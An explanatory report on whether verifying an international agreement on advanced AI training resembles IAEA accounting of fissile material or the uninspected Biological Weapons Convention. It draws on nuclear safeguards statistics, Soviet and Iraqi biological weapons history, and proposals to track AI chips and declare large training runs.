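# Is Advanced AI More Like Fissile Material or Like Biology for Verifying Agreements?

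## What is being compared, and why does verification turn on it?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Treaties on dangerous technologies differ greatly in how much verification they provide for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep accounts of uranium and plutonium in civilian plants around the world, while the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. People who think about an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which case AI resembles, and so about whether such an agreement could have effective inspectors.

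Governments may soon need to answer this question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for slower progress in AI. The last step of his plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he warned that compliance would be hard to verify. Two months later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how the United States and China might check each other's safety commitments.

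### An agreement to declare training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement in which the United States and China each announce in advance every training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. A run above that size breaks the agreement unless the state has declared it and lets the other side monitor it. Neither country has to stop developing AI. Each gets warning of the other's large runs, which is worth having if both fear being surprised more than they hope to gain by surprising the other. Daley admits that a state that expected a small lead to become permanent dominance would have little reason to sign.

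Each government then asks how it would know if the other cheated. In Daley's design, national law requires laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat compares those records with inventories of chips and asks for access to a site when the two do not match. A cheater could build a secret cluster, or split one large run among several firms or countries so that no piece crosses the threshold. A state could also defeat the purpose of the rules without breaking them, by finding a training method that gets from a small run what used to take a large one. If the other side discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

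No inspection removes all doubt, and governments signed earlier treaties without that certainty. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The number of inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A reasonable standard for AI is therefore whether the parties can detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

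### How developers make and run a model

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored as a file. The weights and the model's code together make up the working model. At the start of training, the weights are close to random. The developer feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The methods for doing this are the algorithms. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations of large models and used mainly in data centres, where engineers wire thousands of them together.

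One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP, and the total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. The line in the two-state agreement is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The quantity follows from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

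In an invented example with round figures, a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP a second, and gets 40 per cent of that in practice. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second and reaches a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A state that had hidden only 1,000 of the same chips would need about 290 days. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips a country has can therefore work out roughly the most computation it could have used for training in a given time.

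The product does not include a term for the finished model's capability. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, and counting chips does not measure this progress.

Running a trained model is called inference. It also takes chips, but anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of the weights can do it without repeating the training. Daley points out that reasoning models, which spend extra computation during inference working through a problem, can gain new abilities without a new training run, and that a rule about training runs would miss these.

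Some of these ingredients are physical objects and some are information. Chips are objects, and so are the buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment around them. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview with a researcher who studies control of computing power, explains that algorithms and data sit on hard drives and are easy to copy, whereas several people cannot use one chip at once. Weights belong with the algorithms and data. They cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to duplicate, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Training compute is harder to classify. It is the amount of computation that chips have done, which leaves nothing to weigh or put in a sealed container, so an inspector has to infer it from the chips, the electricity and the records.

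Much of the dispute is about whether AI chips can serve as a physical anchor, meaning a scarce, countable object that a prohibited activity requires and that inspectors can therefore track.

### The two treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the core purpose of these safeguards as detecting in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon.

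The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no formal verification, and states have violated it, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Negotiators later tried and failed to add an inspection protocol.

Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks inside a country to establish that its civilian energy programme is civilian. Verification in arms control between rivals lets each party judge whether the other's conduct fits the limits they agreed on. Its methods have ranged from the very intrusive inspections of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the entirely remote sensors of the nuclear test ban. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to declare training runs would be arms control of this sort, though its designers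 would borrow the IAEA's technique of keeping accounts for a material.

### Chips as uranium, weights as germs

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the clearest early statement of its likeness to AI. Uranium must be mined, processed and enriched before it can be used in a weapon, and states monitor each stage. The paper compares training to enrichment because both depend on an input that is difficult to produce and that governments could regulate. Unique identifiers and tamper-proofing, backed by inspections and satellite images, help states track uranium, and in principle could help them track chips.

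In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gave the reasons in more detail. Developers of the most advanced models need compute, and the amount they used for training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to hide. Compute is also measurable and excludable, meaning that its holders can keep others from using it. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few firms. At its strongest, the argument is that two rival states could track chips from a few factories to a limited number of very large buildings and monitor what happens there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its draft treaty on this kind of tracking.

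Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tested the idea against the record of three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. This depends on someone first developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and on states setting up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker also assumed that AI development relies on thousands of highly specialised chips, and much of his argument would no longer hold if that changed.

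Fewer writers explicitly argue that AI is more like biology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) come closest, in *AI and the A-bomb*. They grant that AI, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs and that few actors have enough of them. But they argue that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safety guardrails by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. They want states to limit what they do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology. They name the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, though they acknowledge that it has no inspectorate.

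Others make parts of this argument without concluding that AI is more like biology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input as controllable as uranium. It cites large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China, predicts that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make such chips themselves, and adds that better algorithms can substitute for hardware. It prefers to model AI governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. In an essay quoted in Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche observe that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

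The case for the biological comparison is serious. The dangerous things are the model weights and the knowledge of how to produce them, which are both information. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory can't reveal the copying as it can reveal that plutonium has been diverted. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller collections of chips. Wiblin and Harris raised the prospect in 2023 that training which once took a specialised supercomputer might move to home computers within a decade or two. Tracking every dangerous collection of hardware would then be impractical and invasive.

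The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different stages of a model's life. AI is most like fissile material while a developer is training a new frontier model, and most like biology once the weights exist and someone may leak, steal or publish them. Klyman and Piliero themselves think that states could control who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing misuse or spread after that would be next to impossible. How well an agreement can be verified therefore depends heavily on what it forbids. Monitoring chips can help verify a ban on undeclared training, as long as training still requires many chips, but it helps much less with a ban on possessing a certain capability.

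### Danger, spread and checking

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually combine at least three separate questions: how dangerous AI is, how fast it spreads, and whether anyone can check that a state is keeping its promises. This report addresses only the third.

Danger is the most common reason for making the comparison, but the least useful for choosing between the two treaties. In a well-known statement, leading AI scientists called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside both pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero list ten things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common, including catastrophic risk, arms races and the danger of miscalculation, but none of the ten shows whether an inspector would have anything to count. The need for finite physical inputs is a similarity that does help answer that question, and they mention it in their text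 but don't include it in the list.

The speed at which knowledge spreads is more relevant, but it is still separate from whether an agreement can be verified. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them documents how Soviet spying undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. The bomb's secrets leaked early, but this did not make uranium and plutonium any harder to count. The spread of knowledge defeats inspection when a cheat needs almost nothing else. Finding out whether AI is moving toward that point requires measuring how much compute a cheat would need.

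Hatz also collects the usual objections to the nuclear analogy: AI is general-purpose, it is digital and difficult to detect, private companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and development is fast and hard to predict. Difficulty of detection is a verification problem, while disagreement about the risks affects whether states will want an agreement at all. General-purpose use matters to inspectors less directly. A cluster that could perform a forbidden run spends most of its time on lawful work, some of it commercially or militarily secret, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart without learning too much about the secret work.

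Good verification would not produce an agreement by itself. Panda and McKeon judge that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and Daley assumes a shared interest in restraint because no monitoring system can create one. Lacking good verification is still a serious handicap. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, predicts that AI arms control will fail without it, just as nuclear disarmament would. The comparison with nuclear weapons can be limited to verification. Panda considers the analogy troubled in general, but he still counts verification among the few areas where nuclear experience has something to teach.

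## What makes fissile material countable?

Most of an IAEA inspector's work is accounting. A state tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors check those statements against their own measurements. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting its own plutonium, but the risk of early detection is meant to deter it.

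### How much, and how soon

Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 4 per cent for ordinary power reactors. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched and as direct-use material, meaning that it is suitable for a weapon without further enrichment. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel to separate the plutonium.

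The IAEA sets a significant quantity for each material, which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, pessimistically assuming that the state has already built its workshops and tested every other part of the weapon. The detection goals in the table below, from the glossary's 2001 edition, roughly follow those times.

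| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
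| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Even the official detection times only loosely match the time a state needs to make weapon components. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the components within the month. The IAEA also accepts longer detection times in countries where it is satisfied that nothing is hidden.

### From declaration to balance

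Safeguards start with a country's declaration to the IAEA. The main accounts begin once uranium is pure enough for a fuel factory or an enrichment plant, so they exclude ore in a mine. From then on, the operator divides each site into zones, records every transfer between them, and reports to the IAEA through its government. The government also submits the plant's design. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that inspectors compare the drawings with the building to confirm that the design is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant.

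Measuring fissile material can be laborious. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the work at Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Plutonium moves through the plant in solution, so inspectors need to know a tank's true volume to work out how much plutonium it holds. The IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels relevant to safeguards and took part in calibrating them. Inspectors watched three complete calibration runs for the most important vessels. They also recorded the pipework with a laser scanner so that they could show later that nobody had altered it. During testing, they found that air collecting under metal sheaths in the main measuring tank was distorting its readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense.

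Inspectors then measure the material. They count and weigh items and send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. They can also take many measurements without opening a container, because the material is radioactive. Plutonium gives off heat, neutrons and gamma rays at well-known rates, so an instrument beside a sealed container can identify what is in it and estimate how much.

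Seals and cameras monitor material between inspections. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. The IAEA treats both as a complement to the accounts. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, pointed out that cameras can watch a spent-fuel pool and seals can close a tank, but that a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves and pumps that much of it remains out of view.

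During an inspection, the agency compares the operator's books with the state's reports and then with the material. It plans for specific ways of cheating, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another site for the day of the visit, or overstating what went out as waste. Commercial secrecy also hinders inspections. Kuperman and colleagues recount that when inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on terms for a visit later that year.

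Finally the operator takes stock, normally once a year, and closes the material balance. The result is a figure called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a reactor or a fuel store, where the material is in separate, numbered items, the balance should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never gets zero, because powder sticks in cracks, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error. Figures that CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group, published for part of the Rokkasho plant in 2007 show an ordinary balance. The year began with 737 kg of plutonium, the plant separated another 1,880 kg, and the year ended with 2,612 kg. That leaves about 5 kg, which the operator divided among waste, nuclear loss, discards and material unaccounted for.

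### When the error is bigger than a bomb

At full capacity the same plant would separate far more. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) takes up a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which implies a throughput of roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. One significant quantity is about 0.1 per cent of that flow, while the IAEA's expected error for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 per cent, or 75 kg.

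Suppose the plant starts the year with 400 kg, adds 7,500 kg and ships 7,300 kg (the stock figures are invented). By its records, it should have 600 kg left, but the operator measures 585 kg. The missing 15 kg is almost two significant quantities, yet it is only a fifth of the expected error, so an inspector can conclude nothing from it.

Statistics give the size of loss that the accounts could reliably reveal. If the agency accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of honest years, it has to set the alarm at 1.645 times the expected error, which here is about 123 kg. To trigger that alarm 95 per cent of the time, a real loss must lie another 1.645 errors above it:

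detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,500 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. A thief who took 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity with the 90 to 95 per cent probability its advisers recommended, and adopted a weaker standard based on what instruments could do. Lyman adds that the agency later dropped that standard too.

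Closing the balance more often would make smaller losses detectable, because less plutonium passes through the plant in a shorter period. By the same formula, a monthly balance would reveal a loss of about 20 kg and a weekly one about 5 kg, though the formula ignores errors in measuring the stock itself. A full stocktaking at a large plant takes around a week, so operators cannot do one every week. Instead, they estimate how much material is in the pipes while the plant runs, and the quality of the balance depends on those estimates.

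Lyman saw little sign of progress, because the IAEA still put the expected error at 1 per cent in 2001. The 2022 glossary gives the same figure. This is weak evidence either way, because the agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and might not have updated them even if the instruments had improved. Discrepancies at actual plants are better evidence. In 2003 the Japanese government said that its plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, then cut the figure to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Officials attributed most of the difference to plutonium in liquid waste. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked solution containing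 about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounting staff found signs of trouble before the safety instruments did, but it took them eight months.

None of these cases was a theft, and a real thief would also have to get past cameras, seals and radiation shielding. But they show that at the largest plants, the accounts alone cannot give a warning within a month. Few such plants exist, and at most other sites inspectors count objects. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants in operation worldwide. Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

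### Why the quantity stays put

Fissile material works as a physical anchor even with errors of this size, because the quantity inspectors measure means the same thing from one decade to the next. A chain reaction continues only if enough of the neutrons from each splitting atom split other atoms before they escape. If the lump of material is too small, too many neutrons escape. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass. It depends on the material and its density, shape and surroundings, and published research can't bring it close to zero.

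Fissile material is also difficult to make, even for someone who knows how. Enriching uranium requires a plant that can separate two nearly identical kinds of atom, and producing plutonium requires a reactor and then a reprocessing plant. Because nobody can copy fissile material, a theft leaves a gap in the stock, and that gap remains however long an inspector takes to find it.

Critics have a good argument that the IAEA's threshold, the "significant quantity", is too high. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common description of it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If 4 kg is enough, a state or group with skilled designers could take enough plutonium for a weapon while staying below the amount inspectors plan around. Moore estimates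 that adopting the lower figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which an underfunded agency can't easily do, and adds that member states regard any change as politically charged.

The objection matters to the IAEA, but it only slightly weakens the case for counting. The two figures differ by a factor of two, and the agency has kept its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium since 1980. A rule based on 8 kg may be too lax, but it was about as lax forty years ago. Training compute so far has no comparably stable threshold.

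### What the accounts left out

An account covers only what a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors visited its declared sites without finding a diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The earlier inspectors had mostly been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and could not tell whether it was complete. Baker judges that Iraq came close to a weapon despite the earlier inspections, and that the shock led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

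The result, in 1997, was the model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state signs with the IAEA. It requires the state to report on uranium mines, certain imports and exports, and some nuclear waste no longer in the main accounts. It also lets inspectors go to places outside the declared plants, where they can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enrichment or reprocessing. Inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence services to decide where to look. The agency can then conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, whereas before it could draw that conclusion only about the declared material.

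In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to figures compiled by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for only 75 of them and was still evaluating 61. Where it has drawn that conclusion, it may reduce checks at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues think reducing these checks is a mistake, because it assumes that inspectors could find any secret plant the diverted material might go to.

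Centrifuges make that assumption harder to defend. The first large enrichment plants, which forced uranium gas through miles of porous barriers, filled enormous buildings and used as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge plant spins the gas instead, which takes far less space and a small fraction of the power, so it is much easier to hide. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, argues that a state could conceal such a plant until it had a weapon, or quickly convert a declared plant from making reactor fuel to making bomb material. Arithmetic supports his second point, because most of the unwanted atoms are already gone by the time uranium is fit for a power station. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms in all for each atom of uranium-235, reactor fuel at 4 per cent has 25, and uranium at 90 per cent, a typical weapons grade, has about one. Jones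 concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment or reprocessing plants at all.

Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every hidden site. But a hidden plant needs uranium. Its owner can divert some from the declared stock, which the accounts may reveal, or build a secret supply chain starting from the mine, which means hiding more sites and people. Bookkeeping therefore makes secret plants harder to supply, even though it can't detect the plants directly.

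All of this depends on inspectors getting in, so it is least reliable when a state is unwilling to cooperate. The developers of Rokkasho's safeguards, whom Lyman quotes, considered open cooperation among the agency, the state and the operator the most important reason for their success. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. In November the head of the IAEA (2025) was still urging Iran to give access to its enriched uranium, whose status he said needed urgent attention.

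The record since 1991 is encouraging but limited. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, full safeguards with an Additional Protocol, but he also found very few known attempts to beat it, and fully successful cheating would not appear in the record. Inspectors under the older system missed several undeclared sites, though in each case someone discovered the programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

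### Counting missiles is a different job

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, to accept safeguards of this kind. They volunteer only selected facilities for inspection and may withdraw material from safeguards, as NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered a total of ten facilities across the five states, and the agency does not audit their weapons.

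Arms control sets the limits on those weapons, and Panda and McKeon want writers on AI to keep it separate from safeguards. A state can break its safeguards obligations just by refusing inspection, whereas it breaches arms control by acting outside the agreed limits, such as by deploying a forbidden weapon. Panda and McKeon add that people who apply the IAEA model to AI are usually thinking of compute used for training or inference within one country.

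The methods differ accordingly. Under some of the treaties between Washington and Moscow, Baker explains, each side simply watched the other's missiles by satellite. Under others, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START agreements on long-range ones, both sides declared the number, type and location of their weapons, checked those declarations on site, and tracked missile test flights by radar. For nuclear tests, a network of about 300 stations monitors for the waves from an explosion and samples the air for particles. None of these methods involved weighing the plutonium in a warhead. Missiles are large, separate objects, so inspectors can count them without a 1 per cent measurement error, but they may miss missiles kept elsewhere.

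Keeping a national account of every advanced chip and opening it to foreign inspectors would be a greater obligation than the United States or China has had to accept for its nuclear material. The United States has at least allowed Russian inspectors at its missile bases under arms control treaties, to which China was never a party.

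## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no inspection system?

The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The convention sets no threshold amount like the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses to plan inspections.

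The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention defines the offence by purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not keep the same culture for a bomb. This definition covers germs that nobody had thought of at the time. However, an inspector who finds a flask of anthrax has to judge what its owner means to do with it.

### A stockpile that can regrow

Bacteria reproduce, so the amount a state holds today is a poor guide to what it could have next month. As an illustration, one gram of a bacterium that doubles every hour would grow to about a tonne in 20 hours, given enough tanks and nutrients. Real production is slower, and turning a culture into a working weapon takes hands-on skill that written instructions don't fully convey. But even the smallest seed culture matters, and one vial is easy to hide in a freezer full of others.

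The equipment is just as ambiguous, because fermenters, the closed tanks in which microbes grow, also make vaccines, antibiotics, animal feed and beer. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that UN inspectors in Iraq had to cover breweries and university laboratories because Iraq could secretly have made weapons agents there. A government that expects a visit can also destroy its whole stock, keep a seed culture and use it to grow more afterwards. Scholars who compare how well inspectors could monitor different technologies class biotechnology as nearly impossible to verify.

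Instead of providing for inspectors, the Convention requires members to consult one another and lets them complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 the Convention's members also agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and defence programmes, but many ignore this agreement.

Technical difficulty only partly explains the lack of an inspection system. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value, so the United States thought it had little to lose if others cheated. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspection on its territory as a general policy. An early British draft would have let the UN investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

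### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Around the time it joined, it began a large expansion of its biological weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an agency presented as a civilian maker of medicines. Biopreparat did make medicines and vaccines, which gave it a good reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. At its height, the whole programme had tens of thousands of staff. The programme relied partly on plants that could switch to weapons production in a crisis, so counting its existing stocks would have understated the threat.

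In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation and demanded an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Convention gave nobody the power to inspect the site. American scientists could not visit until 1992, when they mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

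The programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. British and American teams visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment, including a chamber for explosive tests, that they thought went well beyond civilian needs. Their hosts said it was for defensive work. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a series of mutual visits, but these ended before the British and American teams had seen any Russian military laboratories.

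The Soviet biological weapons program is the worst known case of an arms control treaty failing to detect cheating, but it is weaker evidence against inspection than it may appear, because nobody was inspecting. It does show that access alone is not enough. Even trained visitors who already had a defector's account found that the same room could be explained as weapons work or as legitimate work.

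### VEREX and the protocol

At a review conference in 1991, the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts assessed 21 measures in four meetings during 1992 and 1993. Some measures, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations and watching sites by satellite, required no visit. Others required inspectors on site to interview staff, check records and equipment, take samples or medically examine workers for signs of exposure or vaccination. For each measure, the experts considered whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost and how much it would endanger commercial secrets.

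VEREX concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations of measures could increase confidence that members were keeping the treaty. For example, the value of a sample depends on what the site has declared. A positive anthrax test is very informative at a plant that declares no anthrax work, but adds almost no information at a declared vaccine laboratory.

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would have declared their biodefence programmes (work on protection against biological attack), highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other production sites. A small international organisation would have made random visits to declared sites and asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong. A member that suspected a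 violation could have requested an investigation. The host would have kept considerable control over what visitors saw.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that it would neither detect nor deter a country determined to cheat, and that methods that worked for other weapons did not suit biology. He also said it would put confidential business information and American biodefence work at risk. The United States also objected that the protocol threatened the export controls that supplier states use to withhold sensitive equipment and cultures. In December the United States moved to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

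Mahley was right that visits to declared plants would not find undeclared ones. The protocol's supporters, who included most European governments, reasonably answered that a state hiding a plant it should have declared would already be in breach of the protocol, whatever it made there. Inspectors can prove a missing declaration much more easily than the hostile purpose that an accuser has to show under the Convention. Daley's proposal that governments declare large training runs works the same way.

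The worry about trade secrets was also reasonable. A dust sample from an enrichment plant reveals some information about the process, but a swab from a drug company's tank can pick up the production organism itself, which a rival could then grow. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, still gives fear for pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies' data as the reason governments resist an inspectorate. Chemical companies also have secrets, and their equipment has both civilian and military uses, yet governments agreed in 1993 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private plants. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for, because a militarily useful stock requires tonnes of known ingredients that do not multiply. The politics were also easier, because the American chemical industry helped shape that treaty and supported it, while the drug industry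 opposed routine visits.

Secrecy about biodefence was harder to justify in public. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. They had also built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The plant, which grew only harmless bacteria, supported Mahley's claim that a small facility is hard to spot, but it also gave his government a reason to keep inspectors out.

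The Convention also promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and importing countries have long argued that export controls break that promise. This dispute over exports would remain even if inspectors could detect every secret weapons plant.

### Counting growth medium in Iraq

By the time the United States rejected the protocol, UN inspectors had already spent years looking for biological weapons in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to a research project that had ten staff and had produced ten papers.

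UNSCOM had no stock of weapons to count, so it counted growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow microbes. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. A United Nations report (1995) compared Iraq's imports with its declared needs. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, but in 1988 alone a state purchasing office imported nearly 39,000 kg, supposedly for them.

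At the hospitals' rate of use, that purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the makers guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Iraq had bought only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include the ones its hospitals used most.

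UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of the medium and the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. It had never tried to resupply the hospitals, although tonnes of good medium remained in its stores.

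The missing medium was one of several clues. Iraq had also bought machines for filling containers and a dryer better suited to weapons than to the pesticide project Iraq said it was for. The plant at Al Hakam, which supposedly produced animal feed, had costly air filters and military-style security, and Iraq had falsified a purchase certificate for one of its fermenters. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported a high risk that Iraq had bought these items to make weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. It did not admit that it had filled and deployed weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen its weapons industries, defected.

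Iraq's case shows that inspectors can catch a biological weapons programme, partly through simple bookkeeping, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council had given UNSCOM powers that no treaty inspectorate has. Iraq's civilian demand for growth medium was also tiny. In a country with a large drug or food industry, 39 tonnes of it might have attracted no attention.

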